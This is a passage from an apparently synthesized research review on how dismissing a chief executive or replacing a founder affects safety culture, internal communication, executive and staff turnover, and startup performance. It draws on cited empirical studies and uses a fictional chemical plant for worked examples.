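In the repeated survey, employees' ratings of top management's commitment to safety barely changed in relative terms from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.84), while senior managers' ratings of the chief executive changed much more (0.51). Tucker suggests that some organizations had replaced their chief executive between the two surveys. If so, a management team's reputation for taking safety seriously may survive a change of chief executive for at least a year. But in the 54-organization study, only about four senior managers per organization rated the chief executive, and averages of so few ratings vary a good deal by chance.

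In organizations where senior managers' performance reviews covered safety, top management strongly supported safety even under chief executives with low ratings for ethical leadership. In the follow-up survey, these reviews were more closely related to lost-time injuries a year later (−0.42) than the chief executive's own commitment was. About two-thirds of the chief executives in the 2013–2014 survey said they included safety in such reviews, and about a quarter said they did not.

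This is encouraging for an organization about to lose a safety-minded leader, because a review procedure can outlast the leader. But this is an inference, since Tucker compared organizations with and without the reviews and did not check whether the reviews protected anyone after a change at the top. A successor who dislikes the procedure can also drop it, or keep it but promote the managers who score worst on safety.

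Other senior leaders may also affect safety. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found lower injury rates at firms whose chief lawyer was part of the senior leadership. Tucker suggests that future research examine how long a new chief executive takes to improve a safety culture.

### Chief executives' traits and injury rates

Other researchers have compared injuries under different kinds of leader without studying the intermediate steps. They mostly use records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011.

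Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024), in *Better safe than sorry*, divided chief executives of S&P 500 companies by whether they cared more about achieving gains or avoiding losses. Companies led by those who cared more about avoiding losses, whom psychologists call prevention-focused, had fewer injuries. The researchers' explanation is that leaders who chase gains impose heavier workloads. Downgrades from stock analysts weakened the benefit of a prevention-focused leader, and good opportunities for growth worsened injuries under gain-seeking leaders.

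Researchers in another study identified where more than 500 chief executives had lived between the ages of five and 15, and which of those counties had suffered the most costly natural disasters. Companies whose leaders grew up in the worst-hit 10% had about 24% fewer injuries than comparable firms, the researchers wrote in Claims Journal. The result held after they adjusted for firm size, industry, financial pressure and union strength, according to Education News Canada (2026). The researchers think early hardship may foster empathy, though they did not measure it directly.

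The third trait is breadth of experience. In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) scored chief executives of S&P 1500 companies on how many positions, firms and industries they had worked in, and whether they had previously been a chief executive or worked for a conglomerate. They classed executives who scored above the median as generalists. Workplaces under generalists had 12.7% lower injury and illness rates. At the average workplace in the sample, which had about 280 employees and 21 recorded cases a year, that would mean two to three fewer cases a year.

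The 12.7% is probably too high. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the workplaces within each firm before comparing firms, the difference was 0.48 cases per 100 full-time workers, or about 9% of the average. When they reweighted the data so that the two groups of firms had similar finances, the difference fell to about 7%. They also contrast two well-known generalists: David Cote, whose company Honeywell won recognition for safety, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has faced scrutiny over it.

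These studies support one another less than they seem to. They draw on the same kind of injury records for many of the same companies in the same decade, so an error in the records would affect them all. Plants where managers discourage workers from reporting injuries would also look safe in these records. Researchers have tested a long list of leaders' traits on the records, and found that overconfidence is worse for safety and greed is better, apparently because greedy leaders fear the cost of a scandal. If someone tests 20 traits that have no effect, on average one will look significant by chance.

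Workload seems the most relevant factor in a change of leader, because all three research teams link it to their results. For example, production per employee was about 6% lower under generalists. A new chief executive can raise workloads within weeks by freezing hiring or bringing a deadline forward, without changing any safety procedures. Higher workload is therefore plausibly one of the fastest ways for a decision at the top of a company to lead to an injury.

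The leader's character also seems to matter more when fewer people can object. The link between chief executives' childhood experience of disasters and safety was strongest where they had more power relative to their boards, where they faced intense pressure to meet earnings targets, and where unions were weak. So replacing the chief executive should affect safety more at such companies, for better or worse.

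### Following firms through a change of leader

Comparisons between companies cannot show whether generalist chief executives make companies safer or safer companies hire generalists. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined companies where one kind of chief executive replaced the other. They matched each with a similar company in the same year, and compared injury rates in the three years before the change with those in the year of the change and the three years after.

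The first version of the test covered every kind of departure. The second used the database by Gentry and colleagues to leave out departures connected with poor performance or violations, and kept those due to retirement, illness, death or a new job.

| Change of leader | Matched pairs | Change in yearly cases per 100 workers, all departures | The same, without exits for performance or violations |
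|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist replaces non-generalist | 24 | −1.08 | −1.63 |
| Non-generalist replaces generalist | 33 | +0.85 (borderline significance) | +0.59 (not significant) |

The directions are what we would expect if the leader's background matters. The average firm had 5.6 cases per 100 workers, so a fall of 1.08 is about 19%, roughly double the 9% difference between firms. Such a large effect from 24 pairs is reason for caution, because small studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate effects. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.1 cases to a fall of about 2.1. The analysis adjusted for industry and year, but apparently not for lasting differences between individual firms.

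Even so, this is one of the few tests to connect a change of chief executive with injuries, and comparing its two versions gives a rough idea of whether dismissals differ from other exits. Injuries fell less when the sample included exits for performance or violations, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, improvements may be smaller after a firing because the company is already in trouble or because the upheaval distracts managers. The test was also designed to compare kinds of successor, so it does not show what would have happened if the boards had kept the old leader.

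Zhang and colleagues suggest that the result in the second row is weaker because departing generalists leave good safety policies behind. That would fit Tucker's finding about performance reviews, but nobody checked whether the policies were still in force.

### Long tenure and short-term pressure

*The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* (Singh, Maistrello and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on senior managers for the policy research organization RAND, concluded that longer tenure can improve safety because it gives the organization stability and its leader more experience. If so, frequent changes of leader should make a workplace more dangerous. The review also reported more injuries under leaders who were overconfident or focused on short-term results.

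Selection bias makes the finding on tenure weak evidence against dismissals. If companies with worn-out equipment have more injuries and also replace their leaders more often, longer tenure will be associated with fewer injuries even if leaders don't affect safety.

The finding on short-term results may be more useful, since it suggests that the instructions a successor receives could matter as much as the dismissal. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite links pressure to meet earnings forecasts with heavier workloads and more injuries. Researchers have not yet compared injuries under successors hired to improve weak profits with those under successors hired after an accident.

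### Emails and meetings after a change

A chief executive's influence reaches workers largely through a chain of conversations, and a change of leader disturbs them. In *Communication Within Firms*, Impink, Prat and Sadun measured this with records from a large email provider. They identified companies that had changed chief executive within the same period of about three months, and the provider found 102 of them among its customers. The records covered about 500 million emails and 80 million meetings, and showed how often people wrote and met but not what they discussed.

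In the version published in 2025, communication first fell to 20% below its level in the months before the change. About five months after the change, it rose to 20% above that level. In the researchers' 2022 working paper, the fall was 10% and the later rise was 33%. The size of the swing therefore depends on the method, but both versions show a fall followed by a rise.

The working paper also has estimates for each two-month period, compared with the two months before the change. They are shown below, converted from logarithms to percentages.

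| Months after the change | Meetings per employee | Emails per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | −28% | −15% |
| 2–3 | −25% | −12% |
| 4–5 | +27% | +7% (not significant) |
| 6–7 | +25% | +12% |
| 8–9 | +15% (borderline) | +10% (borderline) |
| 10–11 | +31% | +11% |
| 12–13 | −8% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |

Impink and his co-authors found much the same pattern among employees who were there both before and after the change, so the drop did not simply reflect people leaving.

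The early fall in meetings was similar whatever the type of change, but meetings recovered more slowly where more directors and senior executives had also left, and faster where the new chief executive came from inside the firm. Clayton and colleagues found that inside successors did little to calm investors after a firing. Employees may react differently, perhaps because they already know how an insider likes to work.

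It is uncertain how far this applies to dismissals. Only 20% of the departing chief executives had been fired or had underperformed, while 30% moved to another role at the same firm and 17% retired. The researchers found no significant differences by reason for departure, but noted that their sample may have been too small to detect them. With about 20 firings, the study might have missed a drop twice as deep as the average. If boards that fire the chief executive also tend to remove other executives, the results on recovery would suggest a longer disruption, but that is an inference from two separate patterns.

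The researchers do not claim to have proved that the change of leader caused the swings. Only one change in the sample followed an illness or death, and companies often reorganize or change strategy when they change leader. All the companies in the working paper's sample changed chief executive within about three months of one another, and there was no comparison group of similar companies that kept theirs. A quiet holiday season followed by a busy autumn could therefore look like the effect of a new leader. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the month of the change, but that may not remove a seasonal effect shared by every firm.

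The fall in emails is less convincing than the fall in meetings. Three to four months before the change, emails were already about 10% below the study's baseline, so most of the later drop may have been a return to normal after a busy period, such as the handover. Meetings did not show a similar temporary rise.

### Why people might share less

A new leader might be expected to increase communication at once, since everyone has something to ask. To explain why it fell, Impink, Prat and Sadun use a model that Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek published in 2008. Two departments each have private information, and a head office tries to coordinate them. The first department's payoff is

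π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where K₁ is a constant, θ₁ is what the department's own situation requires, d₁ is the decision for that department, and d₂ is the decision for the other one. The department loses if the decision suits its situation badly or fits poorly with the other department's. The number δ says how important that fit is. Each department tries to maximize π₁ + απ₂, its own payoff plus a share α of the other's. When α is 1, everyone wants what is best for the whole organization. When it is 0, they care only about their own department.

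Suppose Halden's maintenance department needs a ten-day shutdown to replace corroded pipes, production needs none, and δ is 1. Head office sets how many days each department plans for. If maintenance tells the truth, the best compromise is six days for maintenance and four for production, and each department loses 20 points (4² + 2²).

Suppose maintenance claims to need 15 days and head office believes it. The compromise moves to nine days and six. Maintenance loses only 10 points, but production loses 45, so the company is worse off. Maintenance gains from this exaggeration only if it cares little about production. Its best claim is the true 10 days when α is 1, 12 days when α is 0.5, and 15 days when α is 0.

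Head office learns to discount what departments tell it. In the model, departments then can't credibly communicate exact numbers. They can only send rough messages, such as "a long shutdown" or "a short one," and the messages get rougher as α falls. Meetings become less useful, so people hold fewer of them.

Impink and his co-authors assume that a change of chief executive lowers α at first. People no longer know what the organization wants or what it will reward, so they protect their own department. Over the following months the new leader sets a direction, which restores α, and departments have more to coordinate, which raises δ. Communication should then recover, especially between departments and between managers and their staff, and it should recover sooner under good leaders.

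The model accounts for several details of the data. It concerns information that the listener cannot check. People are more likely to exchange such information in person, and meetings fell by more than emails did. Meetings between departments later rose by more than meetings within them. But the researchers chose the model to explain results they already had, so the fit is not an independent test. They acknowledge that simpler explanations are possible, such as new chief executives telling people to hold fewer meetings for a while.

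Applied to safety, the model would predict that falling trust discourages some warnings more than others. An engineer can send a pressure reading to a skeptical manager and expect a response, because the reading is easy to check. If the engineer only feels that a pump sounds wrong, the manager has to trust that the engineer is not just after a bigger repair budget. If trust between departments falls after a dismissal, people may stop sharing such hunches while still sending routine readings on time.

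### From fewer meetings to fewer reported hazards

The communication records give only partial support to the inference that hazard reports also fall by about a fifth after a change of chief executive. A warning usually travels from a worker to a manager, so the most relevant meetings are those that include both. In the working paper, these meetings fell by about 21% in the first two months, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true change could have been zero or even a rise. The same set of records implies that meetings in general more than doubled by the fourth and fifth months, compared with a rise of 27% in the main data, so it is better evidence for the direction of the recovery than for its size.

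The sample also represents mines and refineries poorly. Only 19% of the firms were manufacturers, and the records cover only people with a company email account. A maintenance crew that reports faults on paper or over a radio would not appear in them. Nor would staff who switched to phone calls to avoid a written record, which is quite plausible after a firing.

According to *How Safety Climate Impacts Safety Voice*, employees are more willing to talk openly about safety when they think the organization values it. These conversations can prevent harm. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which analyzing and acting on near misses (events that could have hurt someone but did not) reduced serious accidents later. Neither finding involves a change of leader.

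Health care might be the best place to look for a direct test, since hospitals record incidents and change leaders often. The review *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* set out to collect studies linking leadership with incident reporting, speaking up and repeated errors. It covers how leaders respond to an incident, not what happens when a leader is replaced. Studies that count hazard reports before and after a new chief executive arrives are hard to find.

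If reports follow the same path as meetings, the main danger would be delay. In the working paper, meetings were on average about 7% more frequent over the first 12 months than before the change, because the later rise outweighed the early fall. Suppose workers at Halden normally file 25 near-miss reports a month. If reports fell as much as meetings did, about 26 of the 100 expected in the first four months would be missing. Most of them might arrive by the end of the year, and the annual total would look normal, but a worn valve that someone would have reported in January could stay in use until June.

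A company could check this with its own records. Near-miss logs usually include both when a problem occurred and when someone reported it, so an analyst could see whether the delay grows after a change of leader and compare it with the delay at similar plants whose leader stayed. Counting reports alone would be less informative, because a fall could mean either that the plant had become safer or that people had stopped reporting problems.

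## Who leaves after a leader is removed

Hazard reports come from people who know enough to recognize a hazard, and some of them leave when the leader does. Researchers have measured such departures among senior managers and, by studying young companies whose founders died, among the wider staff. They have not counted accidents after these departures, so the effect on safety is still an inference.

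### Senior managers often go too

Finance professors Edward Fee and Charles Hadlock studied executives at 443 large companies from 1993 to 1998. MSUToday's *MSU professors find CEOs and non-CEO execs get fired at the same rate* (2005), a summary from their university, reports that when chief executives lost their jobs, companies were very likely to fire their immediate subordinates too, particularly if the new chief executive came from outside. Subordinates were fired about as often as chief executives, but their firings were less closely tied to share price. Hadlock attributed this to companies judging managers as a team. Many of the dismissed executives found new jobs, though generally at smaller firms and for lower pay.

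*Co-Worker Complementarity and the Stability of Top Management Teams* (Hayes, Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) used a broader sample, drawn from the lists of executive officers that US public companies must publish each year. From 1994 to 2000, it followed the highest-paid managers below the chief executive. In an average year, 13.8% of these managers left. In years when the chief executive changed, 17.7% left, or 24.4% if the new chief executive had worked at the company for less than five years.

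Companies in trouble tend to lose managers anyway, so Hayes and colleagues adjusted for each company's performance, size and industry, and for each manager's age, pay rank and shareholding. A change of chief executive was still associated with a rise of 4.6 percentage points in a manager's yearly chance of leaving, which lasted about two years. Results were similar when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies in how often managers leave.

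The size of the rise depended on where the successor came from. The table compares each case with a year in which the chief executive did not change.

| New chief executive | Changes of leader | Rise in a manager's yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Employee for more than five years | 538 | 2.1 points |
| Employee for less than five years | 169 | 6.5 points |
| Board member who was not an employee | 43 | 6.7 points |
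| Hired from outside | 164 | 9.1 points |

The three larger figures do not differ significantly from one another, and the figure for board members is based on only 43 cases. Only the figure for long-serving employees is clearly lower than the rest. A board that wants to keep its management team therefore has a reason to promote a long-serving employee.

Hayes and colleagues counted nearly every change of chief executive, excluding only those caused by a merger or spin-off. Their averages therefore include many retirements, after which a new leader has less reason to replace the old team. Fee and Hadlock's findings suggest that departures rise more after a dismissal.

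### Why managers leave together

Hayes and colleagues explain these joint exits by the value of having worked together. Managers who know each other's habits and biases spend less time on misunderstandings, and a company loses that benefit when one of them goes. In the researchers' model, it makes sense for a company with chief executive a to keep manager b as long as

f(a, b) − w_b > f(a, j) − w_j

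where f(a, b) is the profit the pair produces before wages, w_b is what the manager could earn elsewhere, j is the best available replacement, and w_j is what the replacement would cost.

Suppose the fictional Halden Chemicals makes $900,000 a year, before the director's pay, from its plant director's work with Maria Voss, the chief executive. The best replacement for the director would bring in $700,000 and cost $400,000, leaving Halden with $300,000. Halden is therefore better off keeping the director unless another employer offers more than $600,000, because matching such an offer would leave it with less than $300,000.

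The board then dismisses Voss and hires an outsider. The director and the new chief executive have never worked together, and together they bring in only $780,000, while a replacement director would still bring in $700,000. Halden can now afford to match offers only up to $480,000. If a rival offers $500,000, the director leaves, although Halden would have matched that offer a month earlier.

If this explanation is right, a chief executive's departure should mainly lead the managers who worked with them longest to leave. The data offer some support for this. When a chief executive with more than five years at the company left, managers who had also been there more than five years became 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with 3.5 points for newer managers. When a chief executive with shorter service left, the increase for long-serving managers was about 1 point. These differences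 are of borderline statistical significance.

Joint exits have other possible causes. A bad year may lower the board's opinion of the whole team, executives who wanted the top job may leave when someone else gets it, and a manager's skills may suit the old strategy but not the new one. Hayes and colleagues argue that none of these alone can easily explain the pattern in length of service. But they did not directly measure how well any two people worked together, and Fee and Hadlock thought their own results could also be explained by a board losing confidence in the whole team. That explanation is more plausible after a dismissal than after a retirement, because boards usually dismiss leaders when results are bad.

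### Forced and voluntary exits

The chief financial officer is usually one of the chief executive's closest colleagues. *Does a CEO turnover lead to a CFO turnover?* (Talukdar, Mollah and colleagues, 2025) separates forced from voluntary exits in both jobs, which earlier research had not done. It covers US listed companies, excluding banks and utilities, from 2005 to 2019. In this sample, 518 of the 4,393 chief executive departures were forced, as were 567 of the 5,457 chief financial officer departures.

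The researchers tested whether a finance chief was more likely to leave in the year after the chief executive left. Earlier work suggested this was the right period to examine. Fee and Hadlock had found a jump in executобives' departures within six months of a new chief executive's arrival, and Coyne and Coyne (2007) had found about one in four top executives left within a year.

Finance chiefs were more likely to leave after a chief executive left, and the increase was similar whether the chief executive was forced out or left voluntarily. Forced exits of chief executives raised the chance that the finance chief would be forced out more than voluntary exits did, and voluntary exits had the larger effect on voluntary departures. Talukdar and colleagues suggest that boards remove the second-in-command to show investors that they are overhauling management. Finance chiefs who leave by choice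 may want to protect their reputations, or may have lost the colleague they worked best with. The link between the two executives' departures was weaker at companies with high profits or large institutional shareholders.

These labels are imprecise. "Forced" includes cases in which the company's filing left the reason unclear, while "voluntary" includes every departure the database recorded as a resignation. Only 12% of the chief executives' exits count as forced, about half the share that Gentry and colleagues found in a similar period, so many firings were probably recorded as resignations. The test also covers only finance chiefs who left in the year after the chief executive did. If a board fired both on the same day, the test would not count the exits as linked. The connection between dismissals is therefore probably stronger than the study suggests.

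### Staff below the top

Boards rarely fire maintenance engineers for being close to the chief executive, but engineers can choose to follow a leader elsewhere. Andy Grove followed Gordon Moore out of Fairchild Semiconductor to start what became Intel. ASU Now's *ASU experts study how firms can keep workers from following departing CEOs* (2016) describes a theory that other employees may stay because they identify with the company or feel attached to co-workers who do.

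Loyalty among coworkers could help a hazardous plant keep its crews after a leader is dismissed, but it could also lead a whole group to leave once a few members decide to go. Management scholars call the spread of departures "turnover contagion" and the exit of an entire team for a new employer a "lift-out."

Counting resignations around a dismissal is a poor way to measure its effect on staff, because trouble among the staff can come first. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026) scored companies on the workforce disruption they disclosed, excluding every passage about leadership or succession. Companies with higher scores were still more likely to have a different chief executive on the next year's list of top executives. Some of the resignations around a dismissal may therefore have helped cause it, or may share a cause with it.

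*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses US Census data that match employees to employers to track who stayed at startups after a founder died prematurely. Staff turnover rose significantly after the founder's death. The rise was greater in older and larger startups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer or were of the same sex as the founder.

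The data on older startups support the view that employees gradually adapt to the founder, so the founder's influence on who stays grows over time. HEC Paris' *Founder-Employee Fit* (2025), an abstract of an earlier version of the research, contrasts this with the expectation that a company needs its founder less once it has manuals, routines and several layers of managers. The result also agrees with Hayes and colleagues' finding that shared years matter, and poor performance is a much less likely explanation here because the founders died.

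This study's findings, like those of other studies of deaths, may not apply to dismissals. A fired founder, unlike one who has died, may start a rival company within weeks and try to recruit the old company's best engineers. But some employees may have wanted the founder gone and would be more willing to stay.

*Retaining Employees When Startups Professionalize* argues that when founders delegate decisions to hired managers, employees lose chances to learn from the founder and influence the company, which makes them more likely to leave. The argument applies most to people early in their careers and to startups with few founders. If it is correct, a board that removes a founder from the job but keeps them on as a figurehead may still lose staff.

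### How long the loss lasts

*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) measured how long losing one person affected US startups founded between 1990 and 2015. It compared roughly 25,000 startups that had lost a member of the initial team to premature death with closely matched startups that had not.

Choi and colleagues focused on "early joiners," the employees who arrived in a startup's first year but were not founders. Census records do not identify founders, so the researchers counted the three best-paid people as founders if they had been there from the start. For businesses with a single legal owner, they counted the owner and the two best-paid employees.

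The death of an early joiner reduced a startup's employment and revenue by about 6%, and the gap remained ten years later. Startups recovered within two to three years when the person who died had joined in the second year. Founders' deaths did more damage overall, particularly to a startup's chances of surviving the first year after the loss, but an early joiner's death reduced employment by almost as much.

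Losing a second-year employee did less lasting damage than losing an early joiner, which suggests that the vacancy alone does not explain the harm. Choi and colleagues conclude that early joiners carry organization capital, economists' term for the norms, practices and unwritten knowledge that distinguish one company from another. They found that early joiners mattered more, relative to founders, in smaller initial teams, where each person would hold a larger share of this capital.

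Organization capital overlaps with safety culture because both include unwritten habits, so the finding is relevant to hazardous workplaces. But Choi and colleagues measured employment, revenue and survival, not accidents, and a company could grow more slowly without becoming less careful. An engineer who resigns, unlike someone who dies, can also usually spend two weeks explaining things to a colleague and may answer questions afterwards.

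People may also leave because a new leader changes how the company treats them. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that turnover rose at young technology companies when leaders changed the employment model (the basic approach to choosing, motivating and supervising staff), especially among the longest-serving employees. This turnover then hurt the companies' performance. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a decade-long study of Silicon Valley startups by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that companies that altered the founder's model were three times more likely to fail.

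The threefold difference should not be attributed entirely to the change of model, because a startup that is running out of money may replace its relaxed, campus-like regime with strict supervision and then fail for lack of money. A change of leader also doesn't always bring a new model. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024) finds that startups generally become less likely to change after a founder leaves. The more useful result for safety is that long-serving staff were the most likely to leave. They remember past accidents and near misses, including those that nobody recorded properly.

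### When nobody is left who knows

A small rise in turnover can cause a much larger rise in the chance of losing a piece of knowledge completely. Suppose only three operators at Halden know that a reactor's pressure gauge reads low when the cooling water is warm, and the manual doesn't mention it. In a normal year, each has a 12% chance of leaving. If they decide independently, the chance that all three leave is 0.12³, or about 0.17%.

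If Halden dismisses its chief executive and each operator's chance of leaving rises to 18%, the chance of losing all three becomes 0.18³, or 0.58%. Making each person one and a half times as likely to leave therefore more than triples the chance of losing the knowledge. Hayes and colleagues found that managers left at 1.3 to 1.8 times the average rate after a change of chief executive, so the assumed rise is realistic for managers. Operators may react less strongly because they have less contact with the chief executive.

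The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the operators decide independently. They may be friends, and a rival may want to hire the whole crew. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all three leave as a group. For each operator's total chance of leaving to stay at 18%, each must have about a 13.7% chance of leaving independently in the remaining cases. The chance of losing all three is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.137³, or 5.2%.

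| Each operator's chance of leaving | Chance of losing all three in a year | Chance of losing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, independently | 0.17% | 4.0% |
| 18%, independently | 0.58% | 8.6% |
| 18%, including a 5% chance that they leave as a group | 5.2% | 9.8% |

Average turnover is the same in the last two rows, so Halden's personnel statistics would look no worse even though the risk of losing the knowledge is nine times as great. The last column also matters because if only one operator still knows about the gauge, nobody on the site can use that knowledge while that operator is asleep or on vacation.

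A large plant depends on many such facts. If Halden has 40 of them, each known to a different group of three people who decide independently whether to leave, the chance of losing at least one completely within a year rises from about 7% at the normal departure rate to 21% at a rate of 18% a year. The risk also grows over time if managers do not train anyone new. After two years, the chance that all three people in a given group have left is 3.5% at the higher rate, compared with 1.1% at the normal rate.

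How much it helps to train a fourth operator depends on who that person is. Someone from the same close-knit crew would leave the 5% chance of a group departure unchanged, while someone at another site with an independent 18% chance of leaving would reduce the chance of losing the knowledge from 5.2% to about 0.9%. Writing the fact into the manual would be better still, though experienced people often don't realize that the manual lacks something they know.

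Losing the knowledge can lead to an accident only if the cooling water is also warm on a day when the pressure is dangerously high, and the new crew might notice the faulty readings before then. The calculation shows how turnover can weaken one protection, but there is no comparable estimate of how often the others would also fail.

### When departures make a workplace safer

Experienced people also know how to get around the rules. If Halden's three operators were instead the only people who knew how to silence the alarm that stops the line, the plant would be safer without them. A manager's departure can also make a plant safer. An executive who approved putting off repairs for years under the old chief executive may resist a successor who wants to make them, partly because each repair is evidence of an earlier mistake.

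Hadlock raised another concern about managers who stay. Executives suffer badly if they lose their jobs, so they have a strong incentive to keep the chief executive in office, either by improving the company's performance or by making the chief executive harder to remove. This suggests that such a manager might keep a worrying inspection report from the board. A dismissal that breaks up this group of managers could make it easier for the directors to learn about hazards.

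In accounting, there is some evidence that bad practice makes departures more likely. Talukdar and colleagues found that finance chiefs were more likely to leave if their company had corrected its published accounts the year before. To test this for safety, researchers could check whether managers of the plants with the worst inspection records are the most likely to leave after a leader is dismissed. Without such a test, the claim that boards remove careless managers is plausible but unproven. A board may also dismiss people to impress investors, without establishing who was responsible.

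Voluntary departures are even less likely to remove the right people. Employees who leave by choice often have good offers elsewhere, and skilled inspectors may have more of these than careless supervisors. Others may leave out of loyalty to the removed leader. They may have ignored hazards themselves if the board removed the leader for doing so, but they may be the most careful people in the company if the leader was removed for delaying production over safety. The same uncertainty applies to the safety staff who have left OpenAI since 2023.

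Suppose Halden has ten shift supervisors, four of whom routinely ignore minor leaks, and two of the ten leave after the dismissal. The turnover rate is 20% whichever two leave. If both were among the four, the share of remaining supervisors who ignore leaks falls from 40% to 25%. If both were among the careful six, it rises to 50%, and the two new supervisors will learn the job from that team.

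## What happens when a founder is replaced

Founders usually have more sources of influence than hired chief executives, so replacing a founder may disrupt an organization more than an ordinary change of leader. Researchers have measured how founders' exits affect investors' returns and companies' sales, survival and changes of direction. None of these studies measured safety, so any conclusion about hazards is an inference from these other outcomes.

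### What a founder has that a hired leader lacks

The most visible difference is ownership. Founders often control most or all of a company's assets (Haveman and Khaire, 2004), and a founder with a majority of the votes can usually block their own removal. Founders who accept venture capital (money from funds that buy shares in risky young companies) tend to lose this protection in stages. Ewens and Malenko found that the entrepreneur controls a typical startup's board at first, independent directors with a tie-breaking vote join after the second round of financing, and the venture capitalists take control later. In *Do founders control start-up firms that go public?*, Broughman and Fried (2018) question the common belief that founders regain control when a company sells shares to the public, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Facebook.

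Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, and over the next two years he gave investors three of the five board seats in return for two large rounds of financing. When Wily needed more money, the board decided that the company also needed a leader with stronger business skills, and replaced Cirne with Richard Williams. *The throne vs. the kingdom* (Wasserman, 2017) uses the case to introduce data on 6,130 American startups. Investors valued a startup 17.1% to 22.0% lower for each form of control the founder kept, either the chief executive job or the board. At 20% each, a startup worth $50 million if its founder kept neither would be worth $32 million if the founder kept both. Removing a founder would not necessarily close the gap, because founders often trade control for money and experienced staff, which themselves make a company more valuable.

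A founder also has unusual authority to say what the organization is for. Haveman and Khaire note that an organization's identity is more closely tied to its founder than to later managers. Suppose the founder of a battery startup refuses to ship any new battery until it has survived a week of overcharging. Employees may accept the delay because they know she started the company after a battery fire. If a hired chief executive gave the same order, they might see it as one manager's preference, which the next manager could reverse.

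The same authority can help a founder change course. Wharton management professor J. Daniel Kim told the school's publication Knowledge at Wharton that founders have "the authority and the vision to make the changes from within." Some employees are also loyal to the founder personally, which may be one reason staff turnover rises after a founder dies.

### When investors replace a founder

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) provides the best evidence on founder replacements that investors choose. It covers 11,929 venture-backed startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed at the company in another role.

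In the raw data, startups that replaced a founder were less likely to have a good "exit," meaning a sale of shares to the public or an acquisition at an attractive price. Selection bias could explain this, because investors may replace a founder when a startup is already struggling, and a struggling startup may find it hard to attract a good successor. Some founders also leave by choice because they think the company has poor prospects.

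To isolate the effect of replacing a founder, Ewens and Marx used changes to non-compete law in 14 states. Some changes made the agreements easier to enforce, and others made them harder to enforce. Startups replaced founders more often where enforcement weakened and less often where it became stricter. Researchers call such a law change an instrument because it affects how often investors replace founders but doesn't depend on how well a particular startup is doing.

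When the researchers used the instrument, the estimated effect changed sign, and replacing a founder appeared to improve a startup's chances. The *Internet Appendix of "Founder Replacement and Startup Performance"* gives two versions of the estimates.

| Outcome and comparison | Raw difference after a replacement | Effect estimated from the law changes (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good exit, startups of similar age, industry and funding | 6 points lower | 42 points higher (11 to 73) |
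| Chance of a good exit, startups that also share an investor | 8 points lower | 90 points higher (10 to 169) |
| Value at exit, startups of similar age, industry and funding | 25% lower | 5.4 times as high (1.1 to 26 times) |

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. A probability cannot rise by 169 percentage points, and even a rise of 90 is hard to believe. The estimates are imprecise because the law changes had only a modest influence on how often investors replaced founders.

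The law changes may also have affected exits in other ways, such as by letting engineers move more freely. Ewens and Marx checked whether the changes altered the total number of public offerings and acquisitions in a state, and found no significant effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because the margin of error runs from a 31% fall to a 27% rise where enforcement became stricter. The data came from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that Ewens advises and has invested in, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

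The result applies only to startups where the supply of successors determined whether the founder was replaced. If investors would replace the founder at 12 of 100 startups under a strict law and at 16 under a looser one, the result applies to only four of the 100. Nearly all founders who hold most of the votes would be among the 84 whom investors would not replace under either law.

Replacement mattered more when the founder held one of the top jobs, and it seemed to help more when the founder then left the company. In a hazardous business, the founder's departure could take technical knowledge with it. Companies may partly avoid this by keeping their more technical founders, since 18.5% of the replaced founders who stayed had a PhD, compared with 11.6% of those who left. But a founder who stays on as chief scientist may no longer have the power to stop a product launch.

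### Pressure from prominent investors

Investors disagree about whether to replace founders. A partner at the investment firm Khosla Ventures wrote, "Great VCs do not want to replace a founder as CEO. Period." Conti and Graham, in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*, studied what the best-connected investors do. They followed 3,695 US startups from October 2008 to April 2015, and 30% changed chief executive. The figures cover hired chief executives as well as founders.

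Conti and Graham found that, among startups with similar funding, patents, management and location, those with a prominent investor were 7.7 percentage points more likely to change chief executive. They defined prominent investors as the top 5% by number of co-investors, giving more weight to co-investors who were well connected themselves. The increase was 13 points where the chief executive also sat on the board, which they treated as a sign of weak governance. The successors were disproportionately outsiders who had already run another startup with outside investors.

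Startups that changed chief executive were 24 percentage points more likely to raise more money than similar startups that did not, 10 points more likely to survive and 11 points more likely to obtain a patent. When prominent investors brought about the change, the estimates were 58, 54 and 43 points.

These larger figures are probably much too high. They depend on the assumption that a prominent investor helps a startup only by replacing its chief executive, but such investors also bring contacts and a reputation that make it easier to raise money. Matching startups on their earlier records does not solve this problem, because the help comes later. The survival figures have another weakness because a startup that failed in 2010 had less time to change its chief executive than one that lasted until 2015, so survivors would show more changes even if the changes had no effect.

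*Valuable Choices*, the journal version, describes the links with survival and innovation only as associations. It claims more firmly that prominent venture capitalists make replacement faster and more frequent. Their influence was stronger when the chief executive had specialized technical knowledge, which is a concern if that person also understood the product's dangers best.

### Ordinary small firms

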